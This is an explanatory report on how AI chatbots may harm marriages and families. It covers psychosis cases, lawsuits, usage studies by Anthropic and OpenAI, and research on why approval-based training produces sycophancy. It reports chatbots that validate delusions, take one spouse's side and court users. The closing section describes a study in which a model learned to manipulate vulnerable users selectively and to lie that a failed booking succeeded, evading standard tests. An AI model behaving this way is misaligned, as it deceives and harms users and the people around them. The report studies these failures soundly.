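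People may use the term "AI psychosis" to mean different things. A chatbot might cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might trigger an illness in someone already vulnerable, and *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism close to this. Or it might only provide new content for an illness already under way, which has many precedents. A 1919 psychiatric paper described delusions about an "influencing machine" connected to the patient by invisible wires, and radio and television later shaped delusions without necessarily causing them.

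The clinical evidence consists mostly of case reports and reviews of patient records. Moore and colleagues cite a case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot, and a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. These records show that doctors are seeing the problem, but they don't show how the patients would have fared without a chatbot.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The doctors attributed his mania to substance use. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so in his case it seems to have made an existing episode worse.

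The case in Aquilina (2026), *Digital Echo Chambers*, is harder to interpret. A 13-year-old girl arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The timing is consistent with the chatbot contributing to her illness. But she also had a mild fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which can point to a physical cause, and her doctors carried out extensive tests.

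Torres had no history of mental illness, but according to Chandra and colleagues, he increased his intake of ketamine on the chatbot's advice. Ketamine can itself produce symptoms of psychosis, so it is hard to separate the effect of the conversations on his delusions from that of the drug.

Even a chat log that begins before the first obvious symptoms does not show whether the heavy chatbot use or the illness came first. Psychosis can develop gradually, and someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and have many ideas to discuss. Writing to a chatbot all night could therefore be an early sign of the illness rather than its cause. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to follow many people from before they became heavy users and record their sleep, drug use and early symptoms.

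A chatbot can harm someone whose illness it didn't cause. Mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and Mehta and colleagues note that clinically serious ones differ in how strongly people believe them, how much people think about them and how much distress they cause. If Tom were already becoming ill, a chatbot that talked with him every night about Anna's supposed plot could strengthen his conviction, and one that told him to ignore his doctor could delay his recovery.

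## What do the documented cases of broken marriages and families show?

### Chatbots that attacked a marriage

On Valentine's Day 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney. He reported in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) that it declared its love for him "out of nowhere" and tried to convince him that he was unhappy and should leave his wife. Roose answered that he and his wife had just had a lovely dinner. Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023) quotes the chatbot's reply, "Actually, you're not happily married."

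The newspaper published the full transcript, so anyone can check what the chatbot wrote and what led up to it. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he began the conversation after seeing other people test the chatbot's limits. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) reads the transcript as a kind of improvised theatre in which the chatbot played along with its partner. But Roose repeatedly tried to change the subject, and the chatbot kept returning to love. It may have been staying consistent with its own earlier replies, as the chatbots in the delusional conversations tended to do.

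Two days after the transcript appeared, Mollman (2023) reported that Microsoft and its partner OpenAI were trying to reassure the public. A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the most common complaint he heard about chatbots was that they were too boring.

In the second case from 2023, a Belgian father of two in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot from Chai Research. His wife found the chats afterwards, and the newspaper La Libre read them. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, the chatbot tried to convince him that he loved it more than his wife, and promised to stay with him forever. The Markup (2023) reports that the chatbot encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

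His wife believes he would still be alive without the chatbot. He had been very anxious about the climate for about two years, according to The Brussels Times, and the anxiety had isolated him, according to a translation of La Libre's report in the AI Incident Database. In the quoted passages, the chatbot writes as a rival to his wife, but the passages don't show whether his feelings for her changed.

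### Chatbots that took one partner's side

For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, a 2025 investigation for the news site Futurism, Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who said a chatbot had played a key role in ending their marriage or long-term relationship. Nearly all were in the middle of a divorce. Dupré also reviewed chat logs, messages between spouses, court records and at least one recording, but kept everyone anonymous because of ongoing litigation, so outsiders can't check the material.

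The recording is the most direct evidence. A woman is driving with her wife and their young children in the car. She describes her complaints to ChatGPT's voice mode and asks it to analyse them as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. It answers that most marriage therapists would probably consider her wife's responses unfair and emotionally harmful. When her wife asks not to fight in front of the children, the chatbot calls this "avoidance through boundaries". It never questions the driver's account. But the marriage had been in trouble for months by then, and the driver's wife had already asked for a separation.

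In other cases the evidence is mostly one partner's memory. One man had been with his wife for nearly 15 years. They almost split up in 2023, reconciled, and had what he thought were two good years. Then she began discussing him with ChatGPT, old arguments returned, and the marriage broke down in about four weeks. A woman said that her husband quoted ChatGPT when their marriage counsellor challenged him, and refused to go back after that session. Another woman received "pages and pages" of chatbot text from her husband, all of it disputing things she had told him.

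One man's wife had managed her bipolar disorder for years. He said she began talking to ChatGPT late into the night about a mystical being she thought she had found in it, stopped taking her medication and became abusive. Police arrested her after she shoved him into a door. Court records confirm details of the arrest, but the claim that ChatGPT set off her illness is the husband's.

The man whose marriage ended in four weeks did the same thing himself later. He and his wife had agreed not to make large purchases before filing for divorce, but she made one. He spent an evening complaining about it to ChatGPT, which called her behaviour manipulative and calculating and told him to take legal action. He grew angrier as he typed. The next day his lawyer told him that the purchase was fine, and he realised that he had gone "down the same spiral". The case is unusually informative because he is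 describing the chatbot's influence on himself, and because a lawyer checked its claim within a day.

Hindustan Times' *People Are Using AI for Divorce Advice* describes a survey of 133 lawyers at one American family-law firm, in which 80% said clients had sent them letters, draft court papers or strategies that the lawyers believed came from AI. The survey doesn't show whether chatbots caused any of the divorces.

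Dupré's interviewees admitted that their relationships had problems before ChatGPT. Some mentioned money or stress at work, others drug or alcohol abuse or clashes over raising children. Several, who deny any abuse, said their spouse had suddenly accused them of it after long chats with ChatGPT. Dupré acknowledges that some of these relationships may really have been bad and that the chatbot's advice may have been sound.

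OpenAI told Dupré that it was working to make ChatGPT respond with care in sensitive moments and would extend help to more people in crisis, but it did not address individual cases. In a blog post that August, the company had written that ChatGPT should help users think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, without answering for them.

### Chatbots as the other man or woman

The woman in the best-known affair with a chatbot later divorced, but the affair was over by then. In the summer of 2024, a nursing student who calls herself Ayrin told ChatGPT to act as a "dominant, possessive and protective" boyfriend. It chose the name Leo. NZ Herald and Oman Observer (*She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it*, 2025) reprinted the two New York Times articles about her.

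Ayrin and her husband, Joe, were happy but short of money, and were living thousands of miles apart so that her family could pay for her studies. She told Joe about Leo and sent him one of her erotic exchanges with the chatbot. Joe wasn't bothered and compared it to pornography. She spent up to 56 hours a week on ChatGPT and felt guilty about giving it attention she could have given Joe. When she began paying $200 a month for a better subscription, she told Leo but not Joe.

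In January 2025 she noticed that Leo had started agreeing with everything she said. She had valued it partly because it sometimes told her she was wrong, and she gradually lost interest. By then she was talking constantly to people she had met in an online group for users with AI partners. She fell for one of them, a man in another country, and asked Joe for a divorce.

The chatbot may have contributed indirectly, since Ayrin met the man through it. It may also have got her used to a partner who was always available. But the couple were already living apart, and she might have met someone else anyway. Ayrin posted parts of her conversations with Leo, and the account of her marriage comes largely from her. OpenAI told the Times that it had instructed ChatGPT not to engage in erotic behaviour and was paying attention to interactions like these.

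An Arizona couple, whom Bloomberg calls Emma and Noah, were in more obvious trouble before ChatGPT. *Stanovanje okrasil z 'rdečelaso AI', izgubil službo in končal na psihiatriji*, a Slovenian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes a lonely home where Emma was unemployed and depressed and Noah worked remotely. He had used ChatGPT for work and turned to it for company as the relationship got worse. He gave it a name and hung up AI-generated pictures of a smiling red-haired woman. Emma says he became so absorbed that he lost his job. He was briefly in a psychiatric hospital after a violent outburst, and she later moved out. She accepts that they already had problems but believes ChatGPT drove them further apart.

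A divorce lawyer near Washington told Washingtonian (*How AI Chatbots Are Wrecking Some Marriages Around DC*, 2026) that her client's husband had sent hundreds of thousands of dollars to what he believed was a woman on an adult-content site. He carried on after learning that she was a chatbot.

An affair with a chatbot matters most clearly in American divorce law when a spouse has spent money on it. Most states define adultery as sexual contact with another person, so talking to a chatbot does not count. But *Virtual Infidelity* (2025), an article on a law journal's website, explains that a court may treat heavy spending on a chatbot as a waste of the couple's shared property and account for it when dividing the rest. The effect on custody is less settled, though Futurism reports a lawyer's view that courts are likely to question the judgement of a parent who has intimate conversations with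 a chatbot.

*Virtual Infidelity* also claims that family courts in Los Angeles see three to five cases of AI infidelity a week. A reliable count seems hard to get, because California courts can grant a divorce without deciding what caused it. The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages* reports that chatbot apps have become a more common factor in British divorces, but this is also an impression from people who deal with divorces and rarely meet couples who are getting on well. The article also mentions couples who say ChatGPT helped their marriage.

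A chatbot can also cause a crisis without any affair. ETV Bharat's *AI 'दोस्त' पहुंचा रहा तलाक की दहलीज तक* (2026) describes three couples in Indian family courts where one spouse had found the other's chatbot conversations and mistaken them for messages to a lover. In one case, the husband brought the chats to court as proof of his wife's infidelity. A counsellor heard both spouses' accounts and worked out that the messages were exchanged with a chatbot. The couple withdrew their divorce petition.

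### Chatbots accused of turning people against relatives

The most serious allegations are in lawsuits. A complaint sets out one side's case, usually before the other side has answered or a court has tested the evidence.

In December 2024, two Texas families sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. The *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) says that one family's son, identified as J.F., started using the app at 15 without his parents' knowledge. He soon became withdrawn and furious with them, according to the complaint, and attacked his mother when she took his phone. J.F. is autistic and had struggled at school before the pandemic, but his family says that he was doing well at home and had never been violent.

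The family's lawyers published screenshots of some of the chats. When J.F. wrote that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree", a character corrected him, calling them "way too protective". Another told him that his parents did not sound like people who would care about his self-harm. The most notorious message came after he complained about limits on his screen time. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), the chatbot allegedly wrote that it was sometimes not surprised to read about a child killing his parents after years of abuse, and added, "I just have no hope for your parents."

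The complaint describes this as telling J.F. that murdering his parents was a reasonable response. The message expresses sympathy for such a killing, which is alarming in a chat with an angry teenager, but it does not tell him to commit one. Other replies were more responsible, including one in which a character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again. J.F.'s parents could capture only a fraction of the chats, and the company has the rest.

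Character.AI's interim chief executive told the New York Times that the app had extra restrictions for users under 18. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company and Google had agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. ABC 17 News reported that Character.AI and the families' lawyers later promised to work together on young people's safety. The settlement means no court is likely to decide how much of J.F.'s anger came from the app.

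In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had earlier posted several hours of video showing him scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* that the chatbot told him he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him, and affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him. The public chats include no discussion of killing himself or his mother.

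Adams's estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust only the chatbot. Soelberg's estate has sued separately. In *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, its lawyers at Hagens Berman trace the decline in his mental health to 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and say that he had since divorced and shown signs of unsafe drinking. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and listed changes it had made to ChatGPT, but did not respond to the substance of the allegations. Adams's estate says the company has refused to hand over the full chats.

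In April 2026, a federal judge declined to put the case brought by Soelberg's estate on hold while the other case continues in state court. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that encouraging someone to harm himself and encouraging him to harm someone else are not necessarily the same question. The ruling was procedural and did not decide what ChatGPT caused.

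A Maine court has ruled on a similar killing, though the chatbot was not on trial. Samuel Whittemore killed his wife, Margaux, and attacked his mother in February 2025. He believed that his wife had become part machine. That October, a judge ruled that he was not criminally responsible, the Bangor Daily News (2025) and the Kennebec Journal reported. A forensic psychologist testified that he had previously undiagnosed bipolar disorder with psychotic features.

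Whittemore had told the psychologist that he was using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and that it called him smart and special. She said that his focus on AI, along with stress at work, appeared to have contributed to his instability. An expert's testimony is stronger evidence than a claim in a complaint, but her information about the chats came from Whittemore. The heavy use could also have been an early sign of mania. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1491* links ChatGPT to his delusional state but does not establish that it directed him towards violence.

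In a fourth case, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a woman claims that ChatGPT fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous. He allegedly sent them to her family, friends and clients. She also alleges that OpenAI's safety system shut down his account in August 2025 and that an employee restored it the next day.

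OpenAI said it suspended the account in April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to give the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order protects her while the case continues but does not decide whether her claims are true. The logs could show whether the accusations against her began with him or with the chatbot.

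### Would these families have broken apart anyway?

Roose's transcript shows a chatbot telling him he didn't love his wife, the recording from the car shows one condemning a spouse after hearing only one side, and Soelberg's videos show one supporting his suspicions of his mother. These conversations date from 2023 to 2025, so newer chatbots may respond differently.

Adding more cases would not show how often chatbots break up families. Suppose a million married people discuss their marriage with a chatbot this year, and 20,000 of them would have separated this year without it. If the chatbots break up 500 couples and save 500 others, there will still be 20,000 separations, the same number as if the chatbots had made no difference. In both situations, a journalist could easily find a dozen people whose spouse confided in a chatbot and then left. The 500 couples that stayed together because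 of a chatbot would have no reason to contact a divorce lawyer or a reporter.

Noah turned to ChatGPT for company when his relationship with Emma was already getting worse, but a partner who discovers such chats later may remember them as the start of the trouble. Even if a couple would have separated anyway, a chatbot could have made the separation happen sooner or made it more bitter. Some of Dupré's interviewees wonder whether they could at least have parted on better terms, which would have mattered a great deal where children were involved.

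Most of these accounts also leave out one spouse's side. Dupré's interviewees complain, with reason, that the chatbot was given only their partner's side, but readers of the investigation mostly get only the interviewees' side. A wife who used ChatGPT might say that it helped her recognise years of mistreatment, and she might be right. In the Soelberg case, neither Soelberg nor his mother, Adams, can give an account. Adams never used ChatGPT and, according to her estate, did not know what it was telling him about her.

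A case would be much more convincing with the complete, dated chats and some record of the relationship before the chats began, such as old messages or a counsellor's notes. If Tom already calls Anna a liar in his first message to the chatbot, the chatbot can only have strengthened a suspicion he brought with him. If the chatbot uses the word first and Tom starts using it the next evening, his sister has much stronger evidence that the chatbot influenced him, though she would still have to ask Anna whether the accusation was true.

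## How often does this happen in ordinary use?

News reports and lawsuits cover conversations that went badly, and the logs of delusional spirals came from 19 people who had very bad experiences. Finding out how common such conversations are requires examining ordinary ones too, and usually only the companies that run the chatbots can do that.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. A small model first set aside conversations that were unlikely to affect anyone's judgement, such as help with computer code. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 for three risks:

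- **A distorted picture of reality.** The chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming Tom's guess that Anna is lying.
- **A distorted value judgement.** The user leaves moral verdicts to the chatbot. Tom might ask whether Anna is a bad wife and accept the answer.
- **A distorted action.** The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the chatbot. Tom might send Anna a message that it wrote for him.

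The model rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. For the first category, failing to correct a small factual error is mild, while confirming a delusion or inventing information is severe. In one severe example from the model's instructions, a user believes that their husband is a "covert narcissist" who is poisoning them. Over more than 40 messages, the chatbot supports the belief and urges the user to leave immediately, without suggesting any way to check it.

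The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted picture of reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates count conversations that could distort someone's judgement, whether or not they did. The second row also counts reliance on the chatbot's verdicts rather than changes in lasting values.

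The severe rates are also sensitive to small errors. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings of 50 conversations with a person's. The ratings were identical for 74% of the conversations and within one level of each other for 96%. But moderate cases of distorted action were about 50 times as common as severe ones, so if the model had mistaken 2% of the moderate cases for severe ones, those errors would account for the whole severe rate.

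### Relationships and marriages

The risks were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8% of these were rated moderate or severe in at least one category (Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%), compared with roughly 5% of conversations about health or society and less than 1% of those about software. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the overall rates. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could have much higher rates even if it gave the same replies as Claude.

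When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing with them and rarely by inventing facts. These cases were most often about what another person thought or felt.

An AI model also sorted similar conversations into groups and described each group. In one, users in marital conflicts called their spouses abusive or manipulative, and Claude agreed with great certainty after hearing only one side. Many users went from describing quarrels to calling the spouse a monster, and some planned how to leave. When users mentioned something in the spouse's favour, Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were playing down abuse. In another group, people having affairs asked whether the affairs were justified. Claude described their spouses as "emotionally dead" or narcissistic and the affairs as a way of "choosing authenticity".

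This is the closest thing to large-scale evidence that a chatbot encourages people to think badly of a spouse. However, the model wrote the quoted phrases as illustrations, so they are not users' or Claude's exact words, and Sharma and colleagues found that such summaries did not always match the conversations. Some of the spouses may also have been abusive, in which case the user needed support more than a balanced discussion.

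### When users acted

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found signs of a distorted belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%, or roughly 720 in this sample) and of a distorted action in about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%, or roughly 270).

In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe in conspiracies, secret surveillance or someone's hidden love for them. Some then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

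In another group of about 50, users had messaged romantic interests, former partners and relatives using Claude's drafts or coaching. Many regretted it immediately, with comments like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages led to rejection or a worse conflict.

Anthropic calls these signs reasonable evidence rather than confirmation, and the model could not check whether a supposedly false belief about a partner was true.

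Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted, but this is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because their method relied on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message may come back and complain, but someone who has gradually adopted the chatbot's view of what a marriage should be is likely to judge the result by that view and see nothing wrong. The researchers also had no confirmed example on which to test this part of the classifier.

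### More common over time, and popular

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over this period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the risks also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or they may have sent fewer complaints about failed tasks as Claude got better at routine ones, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the rated conversations.

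Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to conversations in general. This fits the experiments in which people preferred chatbots that took their side. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because the share of all ratings that were positive rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and the risky conversations were more common towards the end of that period.

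Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief also rated their conversations above average, which suggests that they didn't realize the belief was false. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values. This partly reflects how the researchers found these cases, since they identified many of them from users' expressions of regret.

### How often Claude sides with people who want advice

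A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looked at people who asked what they should do in their own lives. It narrowed a million conversations from March and April 2026 to about 639,000 from different users. About 6% of these asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those requests concerned relationships. Relationship advice therefore made up about 0.7% of the sample, or some 4,500 conversations.

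An AI model checked guidance conversations for sycophancy by Claude, such as excessive praise or abandoning its position when challenged. It flagged 9% of all the conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate (38%). In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

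Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and in 9% of those in which they didn't. Part of this difference comes from how sycophancy is measured, since Claude can only give in to a challenge if a user challenges it.

More frequent pushback from users explains little of the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship advice, though Anthropic suggests it contributes. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas. If pushback had the same effect everywhere, that difference would raise the rate of sycophancy by only about half a percentage point, but the gap between relationships and guidance in general was 16 points. It probably matters more that the AI hears only one side of the story, or pushback may have a stronger effect when the subject is a partner.

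Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

### Attachment and signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company looked for signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups.

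Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied these rates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people with possible signs of attachment and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. These numbers don't show how many people ChatGPT made ill or attached, because any group that large includes many people with psychosis or mania, and OpenAI gave no comparable rate for people who don't use ChatGPT.

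OpenAI called the rates initial estimates that could change materially as its methods improved. It seems not to have published newer ones, so these may not describe today's users or models.

The share of messages showing these signs was much lower than the share of users: 0.03% of messages suggested heightened attachment and 0.01% suggested psychosis or mania. This would be expected if people who show such signs also send many ordinary messages. A rate per message or per conversation therefore can't be treated as a rate per person, so the figures for ChatGPT users and Claude conversations are not directly comparable.

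### What does one in a thousand mean?

If people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a day and a classifier flags one in 1,000 as risky, it flags 100,000 conversations, but that does not mean 100,000 people were harmed.

Some people will have had several of those conversations. If the average was four each, 25,000 people had them. Many will have ignored what the chatbot wrote, and some would have reached the same conclusion or sent the same angry message without it. One in 1,300 Claude conversations had a severe risk of reality distortion. Futurism reported that these conversations "led to" distortion, though some may have changed nothing.

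Some flags will also be wrong, which matters most when the thing being counted is rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are truly severe, a classifier that catches 90% of them finds 90. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it adds about 100 false alarms. More than half of the flagged conversations would then be harmless, and the reported rate would be nearly double the true one. OpenAI says of its own figures that a system must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

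Other errors make the count too low. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full analysis would have rated as moderate or severe in at least one of the three categories. The analysis also treated each conversation separately. If Tom starts a new chat every evening, each one might look like a mild complaint about Anna, even if his opinion of her gets steadily worse over six weeks.

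A small rate per conversation can also add up for a heavy user. If Tom had 30 conversations about his marriage, and 8% of such conversations carried a moderate or severe risk, we would expect two or three of his to carry that risk. The actual number could be much higher or lower, depending on what he asks and how he responds.

Outsiders can't check most of these figures because the companies hold the conversations. The companies also chose what to measure, and they have a reason to prefer low estimates of harm from their own products. Anthropic did publish unflattering results, including the rising trend and the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice. But it used Claude models to judge Claude's replies, and a model that tends to side with users may fail to flag when another version of it does the same.

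Even a perfect classifier would have access only to what users typed, not to what happened at home. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive advice. Interviews would provide more information about what they did next but would still leave out the partner's account.

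## Why do chatbots push people in these directions, and could someone make them do it deliberately?

A chatbot can learn to take the user's side even if no one intends it to. Companies train chatbots partly on human approval, and people often approve of answers that agree with them, so the training can reward agreement. Someone could also deliberately use a chatbot to influence a particular person.

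### From approval to agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a base model, which has already learned from large amounts of text, into a chatbot. The model first learns to imitate examples of ideal replies. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes replies, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The scoring criteria include whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

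Part of the score often comes from a reward model, a second program that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. Suppose Tom writes that Anna forgot his job interview and that he is tired of coming last. Reply A tells him that he is right to be hurt and that Anna should have put him first. Reply B sympathises but asks whether Anna knew the date. Training might then go as follows, with invented numbers:

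1. People compare the two replies, and 60% prefer A.
2. The reward model learns to score A higher. In the usual formula, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, here ln(60/40), or about 0.41.
3. Reinforcement learning multiplies the chatbot's odds of writing A rather than B by 1.5 (that is, 60/40) raised to the power β, where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

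If the chatbot originally wrote A and B equally often, it will write A 60% of the time when β is 1, 77% when β is 3 and 88% when β is 5, so a larger β turns a mild preference among the raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

The mathematics comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which analyses an idealised version of this training. It also shows that the effect is weak when the chatbot rarely wrote A to begin with. If it originally wrote A only 1% of the time, the strongest of these pushes would raise that to just 7%. A starting rate that low is likely for a false answer about the shape of the Earth, but not for an explanation of why Anna forgot an interview.

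This drift doesn't always occur when a majority favours agreement, because the strength of people's preferences also matters. Suppose people prefer the agreeing reply by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer the other reply by 95 to 5 in the tenth. The average score then favours replies that don't agree, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones.

Raters may prefer A because it feels kinder or because they share the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as Tom would if he gave A a thumbs up. A paid rater would not share Tom's anger, but wouldn't know whether Anna had the date either, so even careful raters can reward a reply that is unfair to her.

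### How much do people prefer agreement?

Agreement is only part of what people prefer in a reply. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed people's choices in data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, but people also favoured truthful replies.

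*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three such collections, accounting for whether agreement was justified. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, though ties were common and the difference varied in size between collections. The difference was often largest when the user deserved agreement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, participants rated supportive replies about 9% higher in quality than critical ones.

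Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers made a chatbot pick its highest-scoring replies, it became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

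Training on approval can make a chatbot more honest when raters recognise the right answer. They can look up a fact, but they can't look up what Anna was thinking.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the chatbot's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

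The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. This wasn't very reassuring, since people would also like a version that flattered them. Some expert testers thought the chatbot felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' reaction.

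The episode is the clearest example of a widely used chatbot pushing people in these directions without its developer intending it. The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI describes no test that removed the thumbs-up data while keeping the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. It also gave no figures on what users did after the chatbot encouraged their anger.

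### Training a chatbot to be warm

A chatbot can become more sycophantic even if nobody rates its replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

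The researchers tested the original and warm versions of each model on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is closer to the results in some of the harder conditions than to this average.

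The table shows how the gap between the warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a wrong belief to the question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

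Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness did not clearly change the gap. Based on these results, a warm chatbot would be least reliable when Tom was sad.

The researchers also retrained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models hadn't become generally less capable, either. They performed about as well as before on standard tests, apart from the smallest one, which lost ground on a test of broad knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a company that relied on those tests would miss the problem.

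This does not prove that kindness itself makes a chatbot less accurate. The warm style included validating language, so the researchers may have trained some of the agreement into the models directly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, might avoid the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. Their main tests used questions with definite answers, although they found early signs that warm models also affirm users more when giving personal advice.

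### Learning which users to manipulate

Chatbots trained on user approval may learn worse habits than agreeing with people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They retrained the chatbot on these ratings after each round of conversations.

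Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful ways to please users. In one setting, users who wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs or steal, rewarded the chatbot for supporting them, and it learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the vulnerable users were not described as gullible. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference from the original model because they didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

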